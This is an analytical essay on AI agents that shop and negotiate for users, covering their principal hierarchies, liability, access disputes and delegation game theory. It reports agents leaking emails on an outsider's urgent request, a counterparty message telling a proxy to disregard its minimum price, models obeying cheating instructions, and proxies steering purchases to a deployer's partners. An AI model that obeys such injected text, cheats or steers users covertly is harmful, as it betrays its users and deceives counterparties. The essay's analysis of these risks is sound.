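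The deployer has the most direct influence. Its standing instructions, called the *system prompt*, go into the model's context together with whatever Ruth types. Developers generally train models to follow the system prompt when it conflicts with what the user types. The deployer could add "prefer listings from our partners" to the system prompt, and every user's proxy would behave differently within hours.

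Daniel's proxy has no such standing, but the model processes its messages in the same context and in the same way. Cheong and colleagues mention AI agents that disclosed 124 emails, some containing bank details and medical records, after someone other than their owner called a request urgent. A human agent who did this would usually have a motive, such as a bribe. The AI agents had no such motive, but this didn't leave their owners any better off.

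Ruth should not be the only one with influence over her proxy. A proxy that followed only her wishes would also help her defraud Daniel. Cheong and colleagues warn against such an "AI henchman". Somebody therefore has to decide which instructions override hers, and for now AI companies mostly do.

### Whose instructions count

Anthropic's constitution for Claude (published January 2026) and OpenAI's Model Spec (December 2025 revision) describe how each company's models should behave. Both rank the user below the business that deploys the model, and that business below the company that made the model.

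Under the constitution, Claude gives the most trust to Anthropic, then to *operators*, the businesses that build products on Claude, and then to users. Claude can still refuse an unethical request from any of them, including Anthropic. An operator may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn Claude against them. Whatever the operator wants, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, so they can look elsewhere, and shouldn't deceive them in ways that damage their interests.

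In the Model Spec's *chain of command*, OpenAI's own rules come first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. OpenAI also forbids its models to pursue goals of their own, including earning revenue for OpenAI. Riedl and Desai, studying the February 2025 version, cite an example in which a customer asks about a competitor's product and the assistant offers to describe the shop's own product instead. That is fine for a shop assistant, which represents the seller, but an agent that a company offers people to help them shop would be disloyal if it followed an instruction to do the same.

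Both documents would let a deployer openly limit Ruth's proxy to partner shops. Neither seems to allow the hidden choice of the $450 item, because it would mislead the user by omission. But these documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, and many of the models that Wu and colleagues tested behaved otherwise.

The two companies take a similar view of other AIs. Under the constitution, Claude should be courteous to another party's AI if that AI is courteous too, but it needn't follow the AI's instructions and may become suspicious if the AI turns hostile. Under the Model Spec, text from tools, websites and quoted documents carries no authority by default. If Daniel's proxy wrote "disregard your minimum price", Ruth's proxy should, under both documents, treat the message as information about Daniel's proxy. Under the constitution, Claude should also treat an approval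 relayed by another AI as a report of the approval and not as the approval itself, for example if the shipping AI reports that Ruth has agreed to share her address.

They differ more on honesty toward the other side. The constitution's near-total ban on lying covers even white lies and protects everyone Claude talks to. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other party but not represent their interests. OpenAI wrote its honesty rules mainly about the user, so a lie to Daniel would mostly fall under other rules, such as those against helping with illegal conduct.

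### What a proxy owes the other side

Daniel needs to know, at a minimum, that he is dealing with a representative. As Riedl and Desai explain, when a human agent discloses whom she represents and has authority to act, the contract is between her principal and the third party. If she hides that she represents anyone, the third party can hold her personally responsible. If an AI hides its principal, Daniel has nobody to hold responsible, except perhaps a developer he has never heard of.

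Riedl and Desai give the example of a bot that books restaurant tables in order to resell them. A restaurant may want to refuse such bots and still accept an AI that books for a regular customer, but it can't if both look like anonymous software. Riedl and Desai want developers to treat disclosure of the principal as part of honesty. Ruth might reasonably object to giving her name to every stranger who asks about a bicycle, and an intermediary that vouches for her would protect the buyer nearly as well.

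Daniel also has an interest in knowing that he is talking to software. Since 2019, California has banned using a bot to mislead someone in the state about its artificial identity in order to encourage a sale. Such a law makes messages like Muse's "Yep, I'm here!" risky, although the buyer in that case was in Toronto.

It's harder to settle how truthful a proxy must be about the deal itself. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer may not knowingly make a false statement of material fact to the other side. But the official commentary says that statements about what a party thinks something is worth, or what settlement she would accept, ordinarily don't count as statements of material fact. If Ruth's lowest price for her bicycle is $200, her lawyer could therefore tell Daniel that she won't take less than $230, but couldn't tell him that the old brakes are new. Under Anthropic's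 constitution, Claude shouldn't say either. It could decline to reveal her lowest price, or ask for $230.

Ruth may lose a few dollars if Daniel's proxy bluffs and hers doesn't. She may also gain, since a buyer who knows her proxy doesn't lie has more reason to believe what it says about the brakes. That gain depends on whether the buyer can find out what kind of proxy he is dealing with.

Some people affected by the sale aren't parties to it. If Ruth's proxy knows about a crack in the bicycle's frame and keeps quiet, Daniel's daughter may get hurt, and she never had a chance to bargain. Riedl and Desai say an AI agent should be loyal except where its actions would break the law. This is a minimum, because the law often requires private sellers to disclose little, and a decent friend selling the bicycle for Ruth would mention the crack.

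### Advocacy and restraint

In 1820 Henry Brougham, defending Queen Caroline before the House of Lords, said that an advocate knows only one person in all the world, his client. Applied to proxies, the argument for *advocacy* goes roughly like this:

1. The other side has somebody to look after its interests.
2. Ruth has only her proxy.
3. A proxy that privately weighs the other side's interests gives away something of Ruth's without telling her.
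4. So her proxy should press her case as hard as the law allows.

People who favour *restraint* mostly dispute premise 1. The bicycle is worth $200 to Ruth and $280 to Daniel, so a sale creates a gain of $80. Two equally good negotiators might settle on $240 and gain $40 each. Now suppose Daniel has no proxy and is answering messages after a long shift. Ruth's proxy persuades him to pay $275, so she gains $75 and he gains $5. He is still better off than without the bicycle, though the split seems hard on him. If the proxy wears him down until he pays $300, he is $20 worse off than if he hadn't bought it.

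Lying about a rival buyer to get the $300 would probably be fraud, but simply never getting tired isn't. More money is at stake in other cases, such as rent. Few landlords would pay a lawyer to haggle with every tenant, but a landlord's proxy could negotiate with 500 tenants at once, and an extra $40 a month from each would come to $240,000 a year. People used to be protected from facing skilled negotiators over small sums because hiring one cost too much, and cheap proxies remove that protection.

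An advocate can reply that the tenants should get proxies too, which would make premise 1 true. Colliander reports that Michelle Vaccaro, who studies AI negotiation at Harvard Business School, told the Financial Times that powerful models could give negotiating skill to people who could never afford a representative. But if the strongest agents go mainly to those with the most resources, the gap could widen. Digital twins have already been less accurate for people with lower incomes and less education, which gives some reason to worry.

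Premise 3 seems right, and it creates a problem for some versions of restraint. If Ruth's proxy settles at $240 out of sympathy for Daniel when it could have got $260, she loses $20 without knowing it. This is the same problem as the $425 offer, though the motive is kinder. A proxy shouldn't hold back secretly. Its limits should be in the mandate, or in rules that everyone can read before choosing a proxy.

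The rules could also restrict the proxy's methods while letting it seek the best result for Ruth. The American Bar Association's model rules do this for lawyers dealing with people who have no lawyer. A lawyer may not pretend to be neutral, and if the person's interests conflict with her client's, the only legal advice she may give him is to find a lawyer. Ruth's proxy could similarly tell Daniel that it works for the seller and that he may want his own proxy. Ruth would lose little by this, and she may lose little from restraint in general, since the ruthless agents in Anthropic's book exchange gained so little.

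In October 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with Anthropic's thinking, that the company had asked law firms how they serve a client while respecting a fair outcome. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) describes the aim as learning how lawyers defend a client without crushing the other side. Anthropic declined to comment. According to 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese account of the same report, the company is working on "negotiation norms" for models that deal with each other. It is considering how often an agent should consult its user and how to make it sceptical of the other side's AI without making it paranoid.

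Anthropic has also explored having the user sign a document that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Colliander compares this document to a power of attorney. It would help with premise 3, because if Ruth signs a rule against wearing people down, her proxy isn't disloyal when it lets Daniel sleep on the offer. It would help Daniel less, because he hasn't signed anything and may have no way to enforce it. The reports describe an idea the company has considered and one person's account of it, so the idea may never become a product.

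### Delegation and dishonesty

Brougham's advocate had a conscience and a reputation, and could refuse to lie for his client. Handing a task to a machine may weaken this check, because people ask machines for dishonest results more readily than they cheat in person, and machines carry out dishonest requests more readily than people do. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (Nils Köbis and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports both findings from 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants.

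Their main task was simple. A participant sees the roll of a die, reports the number, and earns more for a higher one. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others delegated the reporting to a machine in one of three ways:

- *Rules*: they specified what the machine should report for each roll.
- *Examples*: they chose the data from which the machine would learn, and some of the data came from cheats.
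- *A goal*: they set a dial somewhere between maximum accuracy and maximum profit.

About 95% were honest when they reported for themselves, compared with around 75% when they used rules, about half when they used examples, and 12 to 16% when they used the dial.

A likely explanation is that the dial lets people profit from a lie without having to state it. Somebody who writes "if the die shows 2, report 6" can't easily pretend they aren't asking for a lie. Some participants may not have realised that asking for profit meant asking for false reports, although it's hard to see how else a machine could make money from a die that has already landed. "Get the best price you can" is also a goal, and it leaves Ruth's proxy to work out whether the best price requires a lie about the brakes.

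In other studies, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, and both people and language models received them. When the instructions called for complete cheating on the die task, the models complied 93% of the time and the people 42%. When the researchers repeated this with a game in which players report income and pay tax on what they report, the models complied 61% of the time and the people 26%.

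General reminders about ethics did little to prevent cheating. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on the particular kind of cheating, placed with the user's own instructions. People who want their proxy to cheat won't add such a ban. A deployer could add it, but would have to foresee every kind of cheating, which is feasible for a die-roll task and much harder for a housing market.

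The language models in these tests included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both released in 2024, so the compliance rates are a poor guide to what a proxy would do today. Newer models may refuse more often, or be better at recognising when a vague request amounts to cheating. The result with the dial should remain valid for longer, because it depends on what people chose to ask for rather than how good the machine was.

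### Who answers for harm

Suppose Ruth's proxy did tell Daniel that the brakes were new. They fail, and his daughter breaks her wrist. If the proxy were a human agent, the family could sue the agent for the false statement, and possibly Ruth as well. Since the proxy owns nothing, the family has to seek compensation from Ruth or one of the companies behind it.

Agency law makes employers pay for harm their employees cause at work, and some scholars would apply the same rule to AI companies. Cheong and colleagues think the rule fits AI badly, because courts ask whether the employee was doing his job or pursuing a personal purpose, and an AI has no personal purposes. But they accept the idea behind the rule, that whoever can best manage a risk should pay for the harm it causes.

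In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The same year, in *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California let a job applicant pursue a discrimination claim on the theory that Workday, which sells screening software, had acted as the employers' agent. That early decision didn't settle whether Workday had discriminated, but it shows how a court can treat the company behind an AI as the legal agent.

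*Contract law* is clearer about whether there is a deal. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two electronic agents can form a contract even if no human reviewed what they did. Ruth therefore can't get out of the sale at $240 just because her software agreed to it.

Mistakes are more difficult. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered trades that a program had made at about 250 times the market price after a fault on a currency exchange. The exchange wanted to undo the trades, but the court let them stand, and looked at what the programmer had known when he wrote the program. This approach works for a program that follows fixed rules. But if a language model offers a bicycle for $24 instead of $240, nobody wrote that offer, so there may be no programmer whose knowledge would settle the matter. Riedl and Desai expect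 ordinary payment systems to deal with many errors, because a bank can often reverse a card payment.

*Product law* makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Courts may sometimes presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, which helps people who can't inspect the software. The directive covers injuries, damaged property and destroyed data, so it could cover a broken wrist but not a $25 overpayment on a phonograph.

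Disloyalty typically costs the user a small amount of money without their knowledge. Hardly anyone will sue over $25, but a deployer that steers a million purchases this way costs its users $25 million. A user who did sue would also need the deployer's instructions and logs to prove what happened. Cheong and colleagues suggest shifting the burden of proof to whichever company controls the evidence.

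They also point to laws that remove the conflict of interest in advance. California's Talent Agencies Act, for example, forbids agencies to share fees with the employers they negotiate with. A similar rule for proxies would prohibit the deal behind the $450 purchase, and nobody would have to prove how the model made its choice. Prevention also seems better if Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, is right that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work well on agents that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret.

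### Sending a proxy where it isn't welcome

A proxy can loyally serve its principal only on platforms that allow it access. Amazon has tried to block other companies' proxies, and the resulting lawsuit is the leading American case on the subject.

In 2025 the AI company Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional assistant that can shop for the user. The browser runs on the user's computer, takes screenshots of Amazon's pages and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Amazon had told Perplexity to stay off its site. Perplexity didn't have the assistant identify itself to Amazon. If it had, Amazon could easily have blocked it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop.

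The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, cancelled that order on August 4. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Smith (2026) reasoned that the law punishes a person who accesses a computer without permission. Because the assistant is a tool, not a person, and Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, Smith concluded that the user accessed Amazon's computers with the assistant's help. Smith also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal charges for helping Perplexity gain access.

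The ruling concerns only a preliminary order. Smith left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, and whether a company with more control over its assistant would count as gaining access itself. The second question could matter for Muse, which works in a virtual machine and continues after the user closes the app, so Meta's computers may well contact Amazon's directly. According to a footnote in the ruling, Amazon can still regulate access through the terms its customers accept.

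On September 10 the court left its ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On September 20 Muse users began to see a notice that an unauthorised AI agent was violating Amazon's conditions of use (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The next day Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon also objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and seems to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can't see people's passwords.

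So, at least in the western US states, someone who sends a proxy like Comet's to a shop that forbids it is probably not helping anyone break the federal hacking law. She may still be breaking her contract with the shop, which can block the proxy or perhaps close her account. The ruling doesn't require the shop to let her proxy in.

Zhang and Xu ask who should have the final say, and compare three answers in an economic model. To illustrate the model's logic with made-up numbers, suppose a deployer and its users would have to spend $6 million to make their proxies work well on a marketplace, and would gain $10 million from it.

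- *The platform decides.* Once they have spent the money, the platform can threaten to block them unless it gets half of the gain. That would leave them $5 million for an outlay of $6 million, so they don't build the proxies.
- *The user decides.* They build the proxies and keep the gain. But the proxies cause $3 million of extra fraud and traffic for the platform. Safeguards costing $1 million would prevent this, but the deployer has no reason to buy them. The total benefit is 10 − 6 − 3 = $1 million.
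- *Certified proxies get in.* The platform must admit proxies that have the safeguards and may refuse the rest. The total benefit is 10 − 6 − 1 = $3 million.

Zhang and Xu favour certification, but they don't think one rule suits every platform. A shopping proxy mostly handles its user's own business. A proxy in a messaging app such as WeChat also reads what the user's friends wrote, and they haven't agreed to that, so the case for letting the platform refuse the proxy is stronger. It also matters who writes the standard, because a platform that set its own could make it impossible to meet.

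Amazon has launched AI agents too. If it can keep out everyone else's, its customers will be left with a shopping assistant that works for Amazon. Certification would give them an alternative, though not necessarily a loyal one. Zhang and Xu's requirements include the user's authorisation, auditable records, traffic limits and careful handling of data. A proxy could meet all of them and still always buy the $450 item.

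## What happens in theory when proxies deal with each other

Suppose a law removed every hidden commission, so that each proxy worked only for its own principal. People could still get poor results, because what Ruth's proxy achieves depends on what other people's proxies do. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that affect one another, gives some idea of when this will happen.

### Delegation games

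*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) models several principals who each leave every decision to their own AI agent. The agents' actions together determine what everyone gets. The model has separate payoffs for what each agent is trying to achieve and for what its principal wants.

Their example has two self-driving cars, which can each take the motorway or a beachfront road:

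| Car 1 | Car 2 | The cars' scores | The passengers' payoffs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Motorway | Motorway | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Motorway | Beachfront | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Beachfront | Motorway | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Beachfront | Beachfront | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

Each car's own score is higher on the motorway whatever the other car does, so both take it and slow each other down. The passengers get 2 and 3, an average of 2.5. They would have averaged 5 if the first car had taken the beachfront road, which its passenger would have preferred anyway. The *lost welfare* is the difference, 2.5.

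The first car caused this loss by scoring the routes differently from its passenger, which Sourbut and colleagues call a problem of *control*. In a problem of *cooperation*, the agents follow their principals' wishes but work badly together. Either problem can come from the agents' preferences or from their abilities, so there are four measures, each running from 0 to 1:

- *Individual alignment* (IA) is how similar a proxy's preferences are to its principal's, from opposite (0) to identical (1). The calculation first rescales both sets of payoffs, because doubling every payoff or adding ten to each changes nobody's preferences. IA is then 1 minus half the distance between them. The first car scores 1/3 and the second 5/6.
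- *Individual capability* (IC) is how well a proxy responds to what the others are doing, by its own preferences. If its options would earn it between 0 and 10 and it earns 9, its IC is 0.9.
- *Collective alignment* (CA) is how close the proxies' preferences are, on average, to those of an imaginary proxy that cares only about the group's total. It is 1 if they all want the same thing.
- *Collective capability* (CC) is how far the proxies get, by working together, from their worst equilibrium towards the best result for the group. An *equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no proxy can gain by changing only its own.

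For n principals, the bound on lost welfare is

lost welfare ≤ (4K/n) × Σ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r × [(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w* − w₀)] + R.

The first term covers proxies whose preferences differ from their principals', and m̂ᵢ is how much is at stake for principal i. In the brackets, w* is the best average score the proxies could reach, w₀ is their score in the worst equilibrium, and w_ε is the worst they might score if they also make individual mistakes. The difference w₀ − w_ε is the loss from mistakes, and the rest of the bracket is the loss from failing to cooperate. K depends on how one measures distance between preferences, and r converts the proxies' scores into the principals' payoffs. Collective alignment also limits how close the best available result can come to giving everyone their favourite outcome.

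The remainder R arises when the proxies weigh their principals differently than the welfare measure does. Suppose one pickup arrangement saves Ruth $30 and another saves Daniel $20. The first saves more in total. But if Daniel's proxy gives itself two points for every dollar he saves, and Ruth's gives itself one for every dollar she saves, proxies seeking the highest joint score will choose the second, even though each has exactly its principal's preferences. Perfect scores on IA, IC and CC therefore guarantee only a *Pareto-optimal* result, meaning that nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse.

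Sourbut and colleagues tested the theory on randomly generated games. They varied one measure at a time while holding the others at 0.9, and at each step they generated 25 games with about ten outcomes each. The principals' average welfare rose with each of the four measures. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they attributed to small games being easy to coordinate in. The pattern held with up to 1,000 outcomes, though the bound became looser.

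The simulation calculated which outcomes agents of a given capability could reach in these games and averaged the principals' payoffs over those outcomes. No AI model played the games, so the results test the mathematics but provide little evidence about how real proxies behave. In a further test on 100 random games, alignment was much easier to estimate from observed play than capability was, because an observer may never see what the proxies could have achieved. Anyone who wanted to certify proxies for dealing with each other would have to watch them act both alone and together.

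### When loyal proxies do badly

Better control would have solved the problem with the cars. If each car had shared its passenger's preferences, the first could only have gained by taking the beachfront road and the second by taking the motorway. In other situations, even perfect control doesn't help.

Suppose Ruth and her neighbour Maya are both selling bicycles on the same marketplace, and each proxy can pay to promote its advertisement. If both pay, the promotions mostly cancel out. The payoffs, in tens of dollars, go to Ruth first:

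| | Maya's proxy doesn't promote | Maya's proxy promotes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ruth's proxy doesn't promote | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Ruth's proxy promotes | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. If Maya's proxy doesn't promote, Ruth gets 5 from promoting and 3 from holding back. If it promotes, Ruth gets 1 from promoting and 0 from holding back. A proxy that is loyal to Ruth and good at its job will therefore promote. Maya's will too, so each woman gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both proxies had held back.

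The bound gives the same answer. With IA and IC at 1 and CC at 0, the only remaining loss comes from the failure to cooperate, which is 3 − 1 = 2 for each principal. Making either proxy more loyal or more competent would not reduce this loss, and Ruth and Maya would have been better off if both proxies had failed to promote anything.

The loss can be nearly total. If each side got 99 points when both held back, 1 point when both promoted, and 100 points for promoting alone while the other got 0, loyal proxies would still promote, and each side would lose 98 of the 100 points at stake.

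Proxies can reach a bad outcome even when their interests barely conflict. In the Traveller's Dilemma, two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100. Both receive the lower number, but whoever named it gets 2 extra and the other player gets 2 less. Both would like the numbers to be high, but if Maya's proxy names 100, Ruth's does better with 99, Maya's then does better with 98, and so on down to 2. Sourbut and colleagues use a version of this game to show that proxies with almost identical interests can have only one equilibrium, close to the worst outcome. Human players often name high numbers anyway, so the equilibrium may be a poor prediction for proxies as well.

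The argument about promotion assumes that the proxies meet once and choose separately. If they compete every week, each can punish the other for promoting, so holding back may become worthwhile. Two proxies that run on the same model will also tend to make the same choice. Decision theorists disagree about whether that gives Ruth's proxy a reason to hold back, since its choice is evidence of what Maya's proxy will do but doesn't cause it.

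### Sending a proxy unlike yourself

Ruth can't get out of the prisoner's dilemma by making her proxy more like herself, and in bargaining she may even gain from a proxy that differs more from her.

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that a negotiator can gain by giving up some freedom of choice. In his example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for it. He then shows the bet to the seller, who can take $16,000 or lose the sale. An agent can have the same effect. If a company's directors allow its agent to pay at most $16,000, and can't meet again for months, a seller who knows this has little reason to hold out for more.

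Suppose Ruth would accept as little as $200 but instructs her proxy to accept no less than $270. She lets Daniel's proxy verify this minimum and locks it until Sunday. Daniel would pay up to $280, so his best reply is now to pay $270.

The lock works only if Ruth can't undo it. If she can still lower the floor from her phone, Daniel's proxy has a reason to wait. But her right to correct her proxy is part of what makes it her proxy, so she gives up some control by locking it. She also risks losing the sale. If Daniel has meanwhile locked his own proxy at $210, there is no sale and they lose a gain of $80. Schelling described the same danger for people who bargain by letter, since each may send a binding offer before receiving the other's.

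He also noted that an agent's own incentives may make it tougher. An insurance company can threaten to go to court over a small claim more convincingly than a driver can, because it has a reputation to protect in later cases. A deployer that handles a million negotiations has a similar reason not to make an exception for Daniel.

*Delegation and the theory of the firm* (Vickers, 1985) concludes that a person may prefer the results of letting somebody with different preferences decide. Suppose a firm has a market to itself and a rival is thinking of entering. If the rival enters, the firm would earn more by sharing the market than by starting a price war, so the rival expects no war and enters. But if the firm is run by a manager known to enjoy price wars, the rival stays out, and the firm keeps the market without having to fight one.

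Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, worked out what happens when both sides try this. Two firms make the same product. Each has an owner who wants profit and a manager who decides how much to produce. The owners first decide how much their managers' pay will depend on profit and how much on sales. The managers learn each other's terms, then choose their output. A manager paid partly for sales acts as though production cost less than it does.

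Suppose the price is 110 minus total output, and each unit costs 20. If a manager acts as though the cost were k and the other firm makes q units, his best output is

(110 − k − q) / 2.

When the owners run the firms themselves, k is 20 for both, and each makes 30 units. The price is 110 − 60 = 50, so each earns 30 × (50 − 20) = 900.

Now suppose one owner has his manager act as though the cost were 2. That manager makes 42 units. The other firm expects this and cuts back to 24, because making more would push the price down further. At a price of 44, the first owner earns 42 × 24 = 1,008 and the second earns 24 × 24 = 576. If the second owner gives the same instruction, both firms make 36 units, the price falls to 38, and each owner earns 36 × 18 = 648.

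| | Rival acts on the true cost, 20 | Rival's manager acts on a cost of 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owner acts on the true cost, 20 | 900, 900 | 576, 1,008 |
| Owner's manager acts on a cost of 2 | 1,008, 576 | 648, 648 |

Once both owners have given this instruction, neither can gain by changing it to any other figure. In Fershtman and Judd's formula, the instruction corresponds to basing pay 10% on profit and 90% on sales. *The bargaining-sales-delegation game*, by Fanti, Gori and Sodini, calls this kind of result the "typical prisoner's dilemma" of research on managers' pay. Customers benefit because they now pay 38 instead of 50.

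This is a problem for the idea that a good proxy copies its principal. Against a manager acting on a cost of 2, an owner earns 576 if he sends a perfect copy of himself and 648 if he sends a proxy that acts on a false figure for his costs. The more profitable proxy would fail a test that compared its choices with the owner's, although he chose it knowingly and would presumably endorse what it does. Yet both owners would be better off if everyone had to send a faithful copy, because each would then earn 900.

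The result depends on the rival knowing the instructions. If the other firm is going to make 30 units regardless, making 36 only loses money. Fershtman and Judd also assume that the owners don't know market conditions in advance. If they did, they could order their managers to make 30 units each. The distortion fades as the number of firms grows, and Fanti and colleagues find that it can disappear when managers bargain with owners over their contracts.

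For consumer proxies, the assumption about visibility seems weakest. A deployer can change a proxy's instructions without outsiders noticing, so Daniel's proxy has little reason to believe a claim that Ruth's is stubborn. But if somebody builds a reliable way to prove what a proxy's instructions are, people will have more reason to send stubborn ones.

### Binding agreements and programs that read each other

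The same technology could also help proxies cooperate. Ruth's and Maya's proxies both paid for promotion because neither could count on the other to hold back. They could sign a contract under which each leaves a deposit of 3 with a third party and forfeits it by promoting. Promoting alone would then earn 5 − 3 = 2, less than the 3 from both holding back. If the rival also promoted, promoting would earn 1 − 3 = −2, less than the 0 from holding back. Both loyal proxies would now hold back and recover their deposits. Any deposit above 2 works, provided someone can tell who promoted and will enforce the penalty.

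People can sign such contracts too, but a saving of $20 each would hardly be worth the effort. Proxies could make agreements over sums too small for people to bother with.

Unlike people, software may also be able to show the other side how it will decide. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes an established idea called *program equilibrium*, in which each principal submits a program that reads the other program before it acts. Ruth and Maya could both submit this one: "If the other program is identical to this one, don't promote. Otherwise, promote." The programs match, so neither promotes, and both women get 3. If Maya submits a program that always promotes, Ruth's program will promote too, and Maya will get only 1, so she has no reason to switch.

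This works only if the program that Ruth's proxy reads is the one that will run, and Maya can't replace it afterwards. Requiring an exact match is also fragile, because one extra space would end the cooperation. A more flexible program could try to predict what the other will do, but two programs that simulate each other may never finish.

Nobody can read a language model this way. A practical version would put the commitment in a short program around the model, like the code that enforces Ruth's $200 floor. Models seem able to write and reason about such programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models wrote programs that could read each other, and the best models scored above 85% on a benchmark of reasoning about such code.

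Even with perfect commitments, the proxies may disagree about which agreement to sign. Ruth and Maya have an obvious one because their positions are the same. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives the example of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. They could agree to toss a coin for who swerves. But if each expects the other to swerve anyway, both will think the coin toss is a bad deal. Each also has a reason to claim to expect this, even if they don't.

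### Safe Pareto improvements

A *Pareto improvement* leaves nobody worse off and usually makes somebody better off. Oesterheld and Conitzer look for *safe* Pareto improvements, which do this no matter how the representatives would otherwise have behaved. So the principals don't have to agree on, or even estimate, what would have happened without the agreement.

In their example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each leaves the decision to a commission. A commission can send the army to demand the desert, or hold back and use the army only for defence:

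| | Other country demands | Other country holds back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demand | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| Hold back | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both demand the desert, there is a war. A country could also send its leader without its army, but a neighbour with an army would then invade, so neither commission would choose this on its own.

The two governments can do better by giving their commissions public, binding instructions that apply only if both governments give them. The commissions must leave the armies at home, choose whether the leader demands the desert, and treat a clash between the two leaders as if it were a war, worth −3. The commissions now face the same table as before, so they should make the same choices. But if both leaders demand the desert, they argue instead of going to war, and each country actually gets 1 instead of −3.

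Having the commissions pretend that a clash is still worth −3 protects whichever country would have got its way. If they treated a clash as harmless, both would always demand, and each country would always get 1. A country that had expected the other to back down, and so expected to get 2, would refuse to sign.

If each commission would have demanded the desert a quarter of the time, war would have broken out in one case in 16. The agreement would then raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. Neither government needs to know the odds, because the agreement can't leave either of them worse off whatever the odds are. Two companies' proxies could similarly agree that deliveries will continue if talks over a supply contract collapse, while both go on bargaining as though deliveries would stop.

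As in strategic delegation, the principals give their representatives aims that differ from the principals' own. The two owners did this separately and both lost money, whereas the two governments do it jointly and each gains or stays where it was.

Not every game has a safe improvement of this kind, and Sauerberg and Oesterheld extend the method by allowing payments. In their version of Chicken, the drivers get −9 each if neither swerves and 3 each if both do. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. The drivers commit in advance to actions and payments that depend on the result of a symbolic game, which they might play by writing their choices on paper. The commitments turn every payoff v into 0.5v + 2.5. Each driver then gets −2 instead of −9 in a crash, a driver who swerves alone gets 3 instead of 1, and the other still gets 5. Because every payoff is scaled and shifted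 in the same way, each driver's options compare with each other as before. Allowing such payments made safe improvements considerably more common in randomly generated games.

These results rest on some demanding assumptions about the representatives:

- They follow their instructions, and each side can verify the other's.
- They never choose an action that is worse for them whatever the others do, and taking such actions away doesn't affect how they play.
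- They play two games with the same structure in the same way, even if the options have different names.
- They can't make further commitments of their own.

The assumption about names is doubtful for language models, which often respond to wording. A model might bargain harder over leaders than over armies. It might also reason, correctly, that a clash between leaders is harmless, and stop treating it as a war. In that case one of the principals could end up worse off, so the improvement would no longer be safe.

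*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) proposes another method, in which programs renegotiate. They work out what they would have done by default, and if that is a wasteful clash, they move to an outcome that both sides prefer. If both proxies had such a renegotiation clause, Ruth's locked floor of $270 and Daniel's locked cap of $210 might lead to a sale at $240. One worry is that people would then lock in tougher demands, because a clash would harm them less. Those demands would lose them sales whenever they met a proxy without the clause.

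### Cooperation against outsiders

In all these models, welfare means the welfare of the principals, so it leaves out harm to anyone else. If Ruth and Maya's proxies agree not to promote their advertisements, the marketplace loses some revenue, and few people would object. But if the proxies agree not to sell a bicycle for less than $270, Daniel pays a higher price because they cooperated.

If the two firms' proxies agree to make only 22.5 units each, the price rises to 65 and each owner earns 22.5 × 45 = 1,012.50. Customers paid 50 when the owners ran the firms themselves, and 38 when both managers were chasing sales. By Sourbut and colleagues' measures, the agreement would count as excellent collective capability, because the customers aren't players in the game.

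A readable program can sustain the cartel: "If the other program is identical to this one, make 22.5 units. Otherwise, make 30." A firm that submits any other program can earn at most 900. The same device kept Ruth and Maya from wasting money on promotion, and it works just as well for fixing prices.

Competitors who agree to fix prices break the law in the United States and the European Union, whether or not they use software. In 2015 an online poster seller agreed to plead guilty in the United States to fixing prices on Amazon's marketplace with the help of pricing algorithms. A program like the one above would be strong evidence of such an agreement, because it is close to a written one.

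Proxies may also raise prices without any agreement. Fershtman and Judd found that their result reverses when firms sell somewhat different products and compete by setting prices. If one firm is known not to price aggressively, its rival can safely raise its own price, so each owner wants a manager who won't price aggressively. *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives* (Sklivas, 1987) found the same contrast between the two kinds of competition.

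Suppose each shop sells 86 units, minus twice its own price, plus the other shop's price, and each unit costs 20. Owners who set prices themselves charge 42 and earn 968 each. If the owners instead give managers instructions in advance, each tells his manager to act as though the cost were 23. Both shops then charge 44, and each owner earns 1,008. The owners never contact each other, and each does what is best for himself given the other's instructions. The increase is small in this example, but a competition authority would have no agreement to find.

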